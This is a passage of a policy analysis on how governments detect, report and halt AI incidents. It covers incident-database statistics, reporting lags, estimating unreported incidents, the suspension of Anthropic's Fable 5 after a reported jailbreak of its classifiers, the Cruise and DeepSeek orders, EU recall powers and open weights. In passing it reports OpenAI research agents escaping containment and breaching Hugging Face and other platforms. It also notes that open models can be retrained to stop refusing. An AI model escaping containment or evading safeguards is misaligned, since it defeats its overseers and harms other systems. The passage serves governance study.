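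Companies detected only 24 of the 480 incidents (5.0%) through internal monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts uncovered the rest. For 77.1% of the incidents, the study found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. In 57.5% of the incidents, the system was recalled, suspended or removed, usually after the harm had occurred.

The 5.0% figure covers only incidents that became public, and companies rarely publicise failures that they find and fix themselves. Suppose companies discover 1,000 incidents and outsiders discover 500. If 2% of the companies' discoveries (20) and 90% of the outsiders' (450) become public, companies will account for about 4% of the discoveries in a database, even though they made two-thirds of them overall. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge this bias. The true figure could be far above 5%, though the OpenAI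 incidents suggest that it isn't 100%.

The 77.1% figure is even weaker evidence of whether companies obeyed the law. The AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet, so the companies had no duty to comply with them. Many of the systems may also fall outside the high-risk category or outside the EU. And a company can monitor a system carefully without a journalist mentioning it. The researchers treat missing evidence as non-compliance under the AI Act, but under the data-protection law they put 92.2% of the relevant incidents in a separate category for insufficient evidence. If they had used that category as freely for the AI Act, the 77.1% would probably have been much lower.

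Similarly, they found no evidence of a report to the authorities in 82.9% of the cases they considered serious enough to require one. Such reports are usually confidential, so public articles are a poor source of evidence about them. For example, a researcher using only news coverage from August 2026 would have found no sign that OpenAI had reported anything about DSEwiki, even if it had.

Mumtaz and colleagues found evidence of monitoring for 87.5% of incidents that companies detected internally (21 of 24), compared with 5.3% of the others (24 of 456). This comparison, the most striking in the study, is partly circular because they scored monitoring using both keywords and how the incident came to light. A company that detected an incident through internal monitoring therefore received credit for having internal monitoring. A statistical test can't correct for this overlap between the two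 measures.

The comparison based on the American framework is somewhat better because the framework covers more than monitoring. Of the internally detected incidents, 95.8% showed high or moderate alignment with the framework, compared with 58.1% of the others. This ratio of 1.65 is smaller, but even it may be too high, since the framework includes monitoring and well-run companies may be better at everything it covers.

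The 57.5% figure for withdrawals conflicts with *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), in which two language models from different laboratories independently coded 1,213 incidents under rules fixed in advance. They found no stop in about 80% of the incidents, which leaves about 243 with one. Mumtaz and colleagues found about 276 in only 480 incidents. If all 480 were also in Perez's set, the choice of incidents couldn't explain the entire difference, because the smaller set would contain more stopped systems than the larger one.

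The definitions probably differ, and keyword matching may overcount. An article that says "campaigners demanded the suspension of the tool" contains a word for suspension even if the company ignored them. Perez's method seems more reliable, although two language models may misread the same article in the same way. If people checked a random sample from both studies, they could see which figure is more accurate.

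### Longer records from cars and medical devices

American regulators have collected reports on some kinds of AI for much longer. Since mid-2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles or cars with advanced driver assistance. Its first summaries, published in June 2022, covered about ten months and listed 130 crashes of automated vehicles and 392 of cars with driver assistance.

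Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 reported crashes. It had many cars with driver assistance on the road, and they could send crash data to the company automatically. A manufacturer without such a connection might learn of a crash only if the owner complained. NHTSA warned that its figures didn't account for the number of vehicles or the distance they travelled, so the figures didn't show that Tesla's cars were more dangerous than other makes.

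Even well-connected companies have reported late or left out important facts. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because several reports had arrived months after the crashes, although the rules required them within one or five days. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection. Cruise, a robotaxi company, agreed in 2024 to pay a $1.5 million penalty because its first reports on a crash in San Francisco didn't say that the car had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise had filed those reports on time, so measuring reporting lag alone would not have revealed the omission.

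Changes in the reporting rules also affect the counts. In June 2025 NHTSA extended its shortest deadline from one day to five and stopped requiring reports of some less serious crashes. A fall in reports after that date is therefore weak evidence that the cars became safer.

Comparing these counts with police records of ordinary crashes can also make automated vehicles look worse than they are. Blincoe and colleagues (2023), in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019*, estimated that police receive no report of about 60% of American crashes that only damage property. If a robotaxi company reported every such crash, its cars would appear to have them 2.5 times as often as human drivers who actually crash at the same rate.

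Medical devices have an even longer reporting history. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. They linked 60 of the devices, about 6%, to 182 recalls, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The recall system can therefore find and correct some faults quickly, but the other 890 devices may have undetected faults, because a hospital may never notice that a program has missed a tumour.

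Reports of harm are sparser. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) found 943 adverse-event reports from 2010–2023 for a set of 823 devices. A handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports, so most devices had none. It seems unlikely that hundreds of devices ran for years without an error worth reporting. Doctors and patients may not realise that AI contributed to a mistake, and the FDA's reporting form was not designed to capture gradual declines in accuracy.

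In 1986 the US General Accounting Office found that the FDA learned of less than 1% of medical device problems in hospitals. Congress later required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report, but many are late. Everhart and colleagues (2025) examined over four million manufacturer reports on devices of all kinds and found that about 71% had arrived within 30 days and about 9% had taken more than six months. Many of the others lacked usable dates. Gaps remain after decades of enforcing a legal deadline, so the AI Office shouldn't expect better results in its first years.

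### Estimating what nobody reported

An authority can estimate how many incidents it is missing by comparing two lists, as with the two auditors' lists of faults. Suppose the authority has 120 incident reports from companies, and a public database lists 80 incidents from the same year. Twenty-four incidents appear on both lists, so the estimated total is

120 × 80 ÷ 24 = 400

The two lists together contain 176 different incidents (120 + 80 − 24), so about 224 are on neither list. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the total could be anywhere from about 280 to 520 because of chance alone.

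The method requires the two lists to be independent, and they probably are not. A death involving a famous chatbot attracts both journalists and company lawyers, while an error in a small town's benefits software may attract neither. If prominent incidents are more likely to appear on both lists, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low.

The same lists could come from a year with 800 incidents:

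| | Prominent incidents | Obscure incidents | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 700 | 800 |
| Company reports | 50 | 70 | 120 |
| Public database | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| On both lists | 20 | 4 | 24 |

Using only the right-hand column would give an estimate of 400 incidents, half the true number. Estimating each group separately gives the right answer, because 50 × 40 ÷ 20 is 100 and 70 × 40 ÷ 4 is 700. An authority could divide its lists by country, sector or severity in the same way. But the estimate for obscure incidents depends on only four matches, so one more or fewer would change it a lot. However the authority divided its lists, the estimates would still miss incidents that neither list could ever pick up.

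Lists can also overlap too little. If companies reported mostly security breaches and the database covered mostly biased decisions, there might be only 12 matches, and the estimate would double to 800 even if the true number were 400. Mistakes in matching can also inflate the estimate. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents has two entries for the Hugging Face break-in, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (OECD, 2026) and *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (OECD, 2026). The later one adds that the agents breached four other platforms. Someone comparing lists could count these as two incidents or fail to match either with a company's report. If an authority missed six of the 24 true matches, its estimate would rise from 400 to 533.

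Only the authority can make this comparison, because company reports are confidential. It could publish the size of each list and the overlap without naming any company. For the most capable models, the numbers would probably be too small for a useful estimate, but officials could still check each public incident against their files. Any failure by a company to report a serious incident that it should have reported would deserve an explanation.

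### When more reports are good news

A new reporting duty usually makes incidents seem more common because companies report a larger share of them. Suppose a country has 200 serious incidents in one year and companies report 20% of them. The next year, the number of incidents falls to 150, but a new law raises the share reported to 60%. Reports rise from 40 to 90 even though there are a quarter fewer incidents. A minister who judged the law by the number of reports would conclude that it had failed, and a company that reported honestly would look worse than a rival that hid its incidents.

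An authority can partly separate changes in reporting from changes in harm by looking at harms that are difficult to hide. If reports of minor faults rise but deaths in hospital records do not, people are probably reporting more of what was already happening. A study of California's workplace inspections used insurance claims for the same reason. The authority should also adjust incident counts for how much people use a system, because a chatbot with twice as many users will probably be involved in more incidents even if it is no more dangerous.

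A short reporting lag can mislead in the opposite direction, since it usually covers only the incidents that companies report. In September 2026, a register of OpenAI's undisputed reports to the AI Office would have contained the Hugging Face break-in, with a lag of 20 days or less. It would have left out RubyGems, which had gone at least 110 days without a formal report, so the average lag would have looked short. An authority can avoid this error by adding unreported incidents it learns of from other sources and counting their lag from the date of the event.

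## Cases in which AI systems were restricted, withdrawn or paused

The last two factors in the oversight chain are the chance that an authority acts on a finding and the chance that its restriction works in time. Governments have seldom stopped an AI system, so there are too few cases to estimate either probability. The cases do show how quickly an order can work, how much officials knew when they gave it, and what a company had to do before it could offer its product again.

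### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which finds and exploits software weaknesses better than all but the most skilled experts, went to a small group of organisations for defensive work, and Fable 5 went to the public. Much of Fable 5's protection came from classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests for dangerous help with hacking. If the classifiers failed badly, anyone with an account could use abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release.

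Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own teams had spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards beforehand without finding a universal jailbreak. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release. A similar source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said only that officials knew of the release and did not object.

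Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic promptly, but the government found out almost by accident, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

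According to Anthropic's side, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down at about 1 p.m. on 12 June. At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreign members of its own staff in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m., less than two days after Jassy's call.

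### The legal basis

Lutnick sent an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department immediately require a single company to obtain a licence. The letter relied on a 2018 law that permits interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick cited the risk of exports reaching those services but gave no supporting facts. Anthropic had to infer from conversations that the government was worried about a jailbreak.

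Export controls normally apply when technology leaves the country or when a foreigner receives it. Fable's weights, the numbers that make up the model, never left Anthropic's control, and users only sent questions and received answers. Mayer Brown says the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the controls already covered it.

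Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, nevertheless considers the government's authority plausible, because the rules also cover information needed to develop a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks, and a model's answers could contain such information. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that the letter covered the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court little to decide. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so nobody knows whether the power would survive a determined challenge.

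### Two accounts of the same day

David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, officials described the controls as a last resort after hours of talks. Nolan also cites a report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. The evidence for this is unclear, and Anthropic says officials never raised it.

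Anthropic says the jailbreak consisted essentially of asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. The company says it received only verbal evidence from the government, and that the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company later tested eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and that all eight could produce the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of question ordinary defenders ask.

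Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but anyone with Amazon's report could check it by giving the same prompts to the other models. That makes it better evidence than Sacks's description of a cyber weapon, which he offered without a test.

The two accounts of the deadline are easier to reconcile. Anthropic finished its fix more than two weeks later, so a chance to fix the problem within 90 minutes was in practice a demand to withdraw the model. But Anthropic could have paused Fable for a few days while it examined the report. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that this would have prevented the order.

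### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. About 100 organisations regained access, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. The National Security Agency (NSA), whose staff had been using Mythos, had also lost access. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if the government worried mainly about who had access, because it could vet 100 organisations but not the general public.

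The government lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after about 18 days offline. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Someone who tried 100 times against a classifier that missed 1% of attempts would still have a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). However, monitoring might catch such a user, and Anthropic says the answers that get through are too vague to help an attacker.

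The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints about blocked biology questions and restricted coding tasks. The fix made the system less useful to those users, and any count of the harm it prevented would leave out that loss.

Nobody outside the negotiations knew what Anthropic had to do to get the models back. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials first wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. They eventually accepted one new classifier and Anthropic's promises to give the government earlier access to some new models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

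### Did the order show capacity or only power?

The June order removed a product available to hundreds of millions of people. It shows that the last step of the oversight chain can work within hours if the model runs on its developer's servers and the developer complies.

The evidence that officials judged the hazard well is much weaker. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job, according to S&P Global (2026). Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If both statements are accurate, the department's own testers gave the order little support. CAISI may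 have been more worried about the model's abilities than about its safeguards, but outsiders can't tell unless the department publishes the evaluation.

The restriction was also a poor fit for the hazard. Anthropic already barred users in China. The order cut off American companies that were repairing their own software, and it barred foreign researchers at Anthropic who might have helped fix the safeguard. Fable 5 already passed blocked questions to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. The government could have asked Anthropic to send every cybersecurity question to Opus 4.8 until it repaired the safeguard. That would have removed the disputed ability and kept the rest of the product available.

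The government can best defend the shutdown as a precaution. On 12 June officials couldn't know whether Amazon had found a minor gap or the first sign of a general failure. They could reverse a mistaken shutdown, but not a successful attack on the banking system. This reasoning justifies a stop of a few days, but it supports an 18-day stop less well, because testers could have tried Amazon's prompts on other models within the first week.

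Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked for the missing evidence in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked which tests supported the order, whether other models had the same ability, when officials first told Anthropic of their concern, and what criteria would determine the models' return. If officials had recorded those four answers before issuing the order, the record would have been good evidence of capacity even if the order later proved mistaken.

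The episode probably changed other companies' behaviour. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to partners whose names it had shared with the government, and released them more widely in July. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system for developers to give officials access up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow it. In Becker's terms, the order raised the perceived chance of a sanction for every developer of a very capable model.

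The withdrawal may also have discouraged reporting. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and its warning led to Anthropic's best models being taken off the market. The next company to find a jailbreak might tell only the developer. A critic quoted by Nolan similarly said that AI companies may become less open with the government.

Anthropic's promises could give CAISI and other agencies more access and computing power than they had in June, so the episode may have added more to the agencies' capacity than it revealed they already had. But relying on a developer's computing power could compromise the agencies' independence.

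### Two earlier orders

On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the robotaxi company Cruise's permits for cars without a driver, with immediate effect. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The department said that Cruise's first presentation of the video left out the dragging. Cruise disputed this. The department received the full video on 13 October.

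Cruise needed these permits to operate at all, so the department didn't have to rely on a law written for something else. It cited two grounds already in its regulations: the cars were unsafe for the public, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The suspension was fairly narrow, since Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. The department set no end date and said Cruise had to meet its requirements before the suspension would be lifted. Two days after the suspension, the company stopped its driverless cars nationwide. General Motors, Cruise's owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before any driverless service had returned to California.

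The department acted 22 days after the crash but only 11 days after it received the full video, so better reporting could have halved the delay. Cruise's cars stayed on the road in the meantime, and the department was lucky that no similar crash occurred.

Italy's order against the Chinese company DeepSeek was faster, but its effect was less certain. On 28 January 2025 the Italian data-protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation.

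DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores the day before the order, so the authority's questions may have caused this, but the order could not have. The evidence also differed from that in the other cases, because the authority acted on the company's refusal to explain how it handled data, and nobody had shown that the chatbot was dangerous. This is a useful precedent for precaution, because a company would otherwise benefit from refusing to answer a regulator's questions.

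### The EU's route to a recall

Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to stop a model, but it would normally go through several steps first.

The AI Office can begin by asking a provider for documents and information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for a misleading answer. The AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 if the answers are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and ask for access to the model, including its source code.

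In the third step, set out in *Article 93*, the European Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that refuses a measure, withholds information or denies access.

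Under Article 93, the Commission can demand steps to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restriction and recall doesn't repeat this condition. Read literally, the article therefore defines the evidence needed for the most drastic measure less clearly than the evidence needed for a milder one. But EU courts require measures to be proportionate, so the Commission would be unwise to recall a model without evaluating it.

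The fine may also be too small to enforce a recall. In the earlier example, a three-month withdrawal would cost the developer twice the maximum fine, so ignoring a recall would be cheaper unless the Commission fined the company repeatedly. Lutnick's letter, by contrast, threatened criminal penalties. Christoph gives a lower maximum fine of 1% of turnover for withholding information or access, but *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, on ai-act-law.eu, applies the usual 3% maximum.

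So far the Commission has publicly used mainly the first step, requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August. That is compatible with Borak (2026), who reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, and with Cornelißen, who says only that they went out at the end of the month. One set of questions concerned safety and security, and the other copyright and transparency. Providers of the most capable models also had to explain how they were meeting their extra duties.

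On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told journalists that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. By mid-October, further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic had followed. No restriction, recall or fine under these powers had become public by early December.

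The AI Office calls technical talks with companies its first tool of choice, in line with Ayres and Braithwaite's advice to start with the mildest measures, so four months without a recall isn't evidence of weakness. This slower route also gives a company reasons and a hearing, which Anthropic didn't get in June. But it would be too slow in an emergency. If the Commission allowed two weeks for documents, a month for an evaluation and two weeks for talks, it would take two months to reach a decision that took the US government less than two days. The talks are optional, and the Commission would do well to decide in advance which findings justify skipping them.

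### Companies that stopped themselves

A developer needs no legal authority to stop its own model, and it usually has the evidence before anyone else. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It had announced a two-week pause of some training in August. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has them continually test the barriers that contain them. A central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

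The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, staff had weeks of warning signs but let the tests continue. Cutting the technical delay from an hour to 35 seconds would not have changed that decision. The shorter delay could matter a great deal when an agent is already attacking another company's computers, if someone on duty has the authority to stop it and no copy is running outside OpenAI's systems.

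Anthropic's most recent stop was more precautionary. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

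*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates the effect of the six-week training delay. In their model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. This is a forecast rather than a measurement, but a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its competitors haven't stopped. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to fix a security weakness that would have let someone steal the model, a benefit that the number of days gained measures poorly.

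Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company would have waited anyway. A shortage of chips or an unfinished data centre could cause the same delay, and a company would prefer to describe the delay as caution. Anthropic could let METR's embedded staff compare the old and new training schedules and check what security work the company completed by January. But no outsider can make Anthropic keep to the delay, and the company alone decides when its filters are good enough.

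### Who may block a model, and on what proof

Two days before Lutnick's letter, Amodei published an essay proposing mandatory testing by a qualified third party for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model if testing found unacceptable risks. Rozenshtein notes that Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. When the government used such a blocking power against Anthropic in June, its order came with neither the independent assessment nor the protection.

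A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that Politico published in October, set a much higher standard of proof. TNW reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that wording.

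As with false alarms, the right standard depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that a model is hazardous, H the harm that blocking it would prevent and C the cost of blocking it. Blocking is worthwhile if

p × H > C, or p > C ÷ H

If the harm from a model would be 100 times the loss from blocking it, the government should block it when the probability of harm is above 1%. A court that asked whether the model was more likely than not to be hazardous would use a threshold of 50%, which is right only if the harm is twice the loss. Requiring proof of an imminent catastrophe therefore rules out many cases in which precaution would be most valuable. This requirement resembles the burden of proof that Sachs blamed for crippling chemical regulation.

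With a very low threshold, officials could justify blocking whichever company they disliked, because almost any capable model has a 1% chance of some serious misuse. This is a real possibility. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use, and Rozenshtein quotes the Defense Secretary celebrating the export controls. Sacks denied any connection, but a judge reviewing Lutnick's letter would have had few facts to test that denial.

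A law could deal with both problems by linking the standard of proof to the length of the stop. Officials might stop a model for a week based on one credible test report, which they would have to give to the developer. Extending the stop to a month would require an independent evaluation that also tested comparable models. A longer stop would need a court's approval. Under such a law, the government could still have stopped Fable 5 on 12 June, but it would have had to produce the comparison with other models by 19 June. The law would also have to limit the use of export controls against hosted models, or officials could avoid its requirements by sending another letter.

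Amodei's November proposals would let the government act earlier. They include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and a power to block risky training. They also include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. This would address some of the risk from models that only a company's own staff can use. But officials can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so they would have to base a decision to block training on something they can inspect, such as whether the developer's containment is ready, and on a forecast of the model's abilities.

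Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The concern is that large developers can afford assessments and resident evaluators, while new competitors can't. Applying the rules only to the most capable models would reduce this problem, but wouldn't remove it for a small company about to build one. Safety advocates think Anthropic's bill leaves the government too weak, and Sacks thinks Amodei's plan protects incumbents. Both criticisms can be right, because a law can be expensive to comply with and also set a standard of proof that no official could meet.

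### Why nobody can recall released weights

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because every user depended on its servers or those of its cloud partners. The developer of an open-weight model, however, publishes the weights for anyone to download and run on a suitable computer without contacting the developer. Those copies keep working even if the developer switches off its own service.

An authority can order websites to remove a published model's files and forbid companies to use the model in their products. Most companies will obey, so a recall could reduce everyday harms such as biased hiring decisions. It does little against a determined attacker, who needs only one copy. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99% of them delete it on request, 100 copies remain, and any of their owners can put the files online again. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos,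 But Major Questions Remain*, notes that nobody can practically contain the distribution of weights after publication.

The developer can't add a safeguard to those copies either. Anthropic responded to Amazon's report by adding a new classifier on its own servers, but someone running an open-weight model can leave out any classifier that came with it and retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Later discoveries about a hazard are therefore much less useful, because nobody can use them to correct the copies already in circulation.

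Italy's order against DeepSeek came ten days after the company published the weights of its R1 model, and other companies were soon running the model on their own servers. This mattered little to the Italian authority, because Italians who used those copies sent no personal data to DeepSeek. If the authority had been worried about what the model could do, its order would have achieved very little.

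Open weights also weaken restrictions on other models. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, an open-weights model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 and produce the same exploit. If Amazon's technique had exposed a dangerous ability, the June order would have left that ability available to anyone who could run Kimi.

Precaution can be fully effective only before the developer publishes an open-weight model. A law that requires proof of imminent harm would usually allow action too late, because the harm might still be a year away when the developer releases the model. The authority would need to finish its evaluation before publication and accept weaker evidence than it would for a hosted model, which it could still withdraw later.

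### The cases compared

The EU's recall power is missing from this table because the Commission has not used it.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Cruise | DeepSeek | OpenAI's September pause | Anthropic's training delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export controls, in a new and disputed use | State permits for driverless cars | EU data-protection law | None; voluntary | None; voluntary |
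| Evidence | Amazon's report of a jailbreak; no published government test | A crash, a video and missing information | The company's refusal to explain its use of data | A research model's limited internet access | No incident; general concern about security and alignment |
| Notice to the company | 90 minutes, by Anthropic's account | Order took effect at once | Questions two days earlier | Not applicable | Not applicable |
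| Time to effect | Under 5 hours from the letter | Immediate, 22 days after the crash | Unclear; the app left the stores a day before the order | Not published | Delay until at least January |
| Breadth | All users worldwide | Driverless cars in California; Cruise then stopped nationwide | Italian users' data; published weights unaffected | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Main training of the next model; smaller research continues |
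| Outside review | None before the order; later a lawsuit and questions from Congress | Hearing available | Italian courts | None required | None required |
| Conditions for return | Negotiated in private; new classifier and promises | Department's safety requirements; no end date | Compliance with data-protection law | OpenAI's own decision | Anthropic's own decision |

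## Combining the measures: drills, scorecards and their misuse

Governments have so rarely stopped a major AI model that real cases can't show how reliably they could do it again. Perez found that only seven of 40 AI governance instruments contain binding requirements to stop a system, so many officials may face their first emergency without practice. People who have the means to stop something may not use them. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the foot of an escalator near Boston and died ten days later. Riders had passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button.

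Nuclear regulators and central banks also prepare for events that may not happen for decades by rehearsing or simulating them and scoring the results.

### Emergency exercises at nuclear plants

Operators of American nuclear plants must rehearse a radiation emergency every two years while inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) watch. Staff have to classify the emergency correctly, notify state and local officials within 15 minutes, and recommend how to protect the public. Under the NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026), the operator then criticises its own performance. Inspectors withhold their findings until it has finished, to see whether it notices its mistakes. A correct action can count as a failure if the participant was prompted. The NRC can also ask for a new exercise if staff have recently practised the same scenario.

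Each classification, notification and recommendation counts as one opportunity. The plant's score is the share of opportunities over two years in which staff acted accurately and on time. A score below 90% brings extra oversight, and below 70% the NRC takes a direct part in the corrections. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) traces the 90% threshold to exercises in 1994–1997, which had 51 failures in about 1,410 opportunities, a success rate of 96%. But the NRC counted every opportunity as a success unless an inspector had reported a problem.

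The 90% threshold is lenient. The NRC expects about 60 opportunities a year, or 120 over two years. A plant whose staff fail 8% of the time, more than twice the average rate, would score below 90% only about one time in six. When the NRC checked the measure against data from 70 plants, the low scores generally came from plants whose emergency preparedness it already considered to be declining. This is modest support for the measure, because it compares one set of NRC judgements with another.

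A real emergency is a better check. On 15 February 2000 a tube ruptured in a steam generator at Indian Point 2, about 25 miles from New York City. The radiation released was harmless, but the response was slow. According to the NRC's *Final Significance Determination and Notice of Violation* (2000), the operator took 100 minutes to staff its emergency centres, against a limit of 60. Accounting for everyone on site took 138 minutes instead of 30.

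According to GAO's *Progress Made in Emergency Preparedness at Indian Point 2* (2001), inspectors had found delays in activating the staff's pagers in 1998 and again in 1999, and the complicated paging process was the main reason for the late staffing in 2000. The plant's drill score rose from 91.2% to 95.2% between April 2000 and March 2001, but in April 2001 inspectors still found communication and training problems like the earlier ones.

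The score could be high while these problems continued because it covers classification, notification and recommendations, not how quickly staff arrive. The NRC introduced it only after the emergency, so nobody knows whether it would have given a warning. The inspectors did give one in their detailed findings, but the operator failed to fix the problem. This evidence comes from only one plant and a minor event. GAO found that American plants had reported no emergency of the most serious kind since 1981, so there was no real case to compare with the exercises that rehearsed one.

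### Stress tests of banks

In a bank stress test, regulators estimate how much money banks would lose in an imaginary crisis. The Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, tested 32 large banks against a recession in which unemployment reaches 10%, house prices fall by 30% and share prices by 58%. It uses its own models and scenarios, with data from the banks. It projected that the banks would lose almost $708 billion and that their main capital ratio, which compares their own funds with the riskiness of their assets, would fall from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%, well above the minimum of 4.5%.

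A poor result normally increases the capital buffer that a bank must hold, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. The 2026 test had no such effect because the Federal Reserve had frozen the buffers until 2027 while it considered public comments on its models.

There is some evidence that stress tests predict real losses. *Backtesting European Stress Tests* (Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara, 2017) used banks' projections to estimate how sensitive each bank was to the economy, then entered the economic conditions that followed and compared the predicted losses with the real ones. The predictions were good and, on average, unbiased. But a model that predicts ordinary losses may still fail in a severe recession, when a regulator needs it most.

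### Rehearsing an AI emergency

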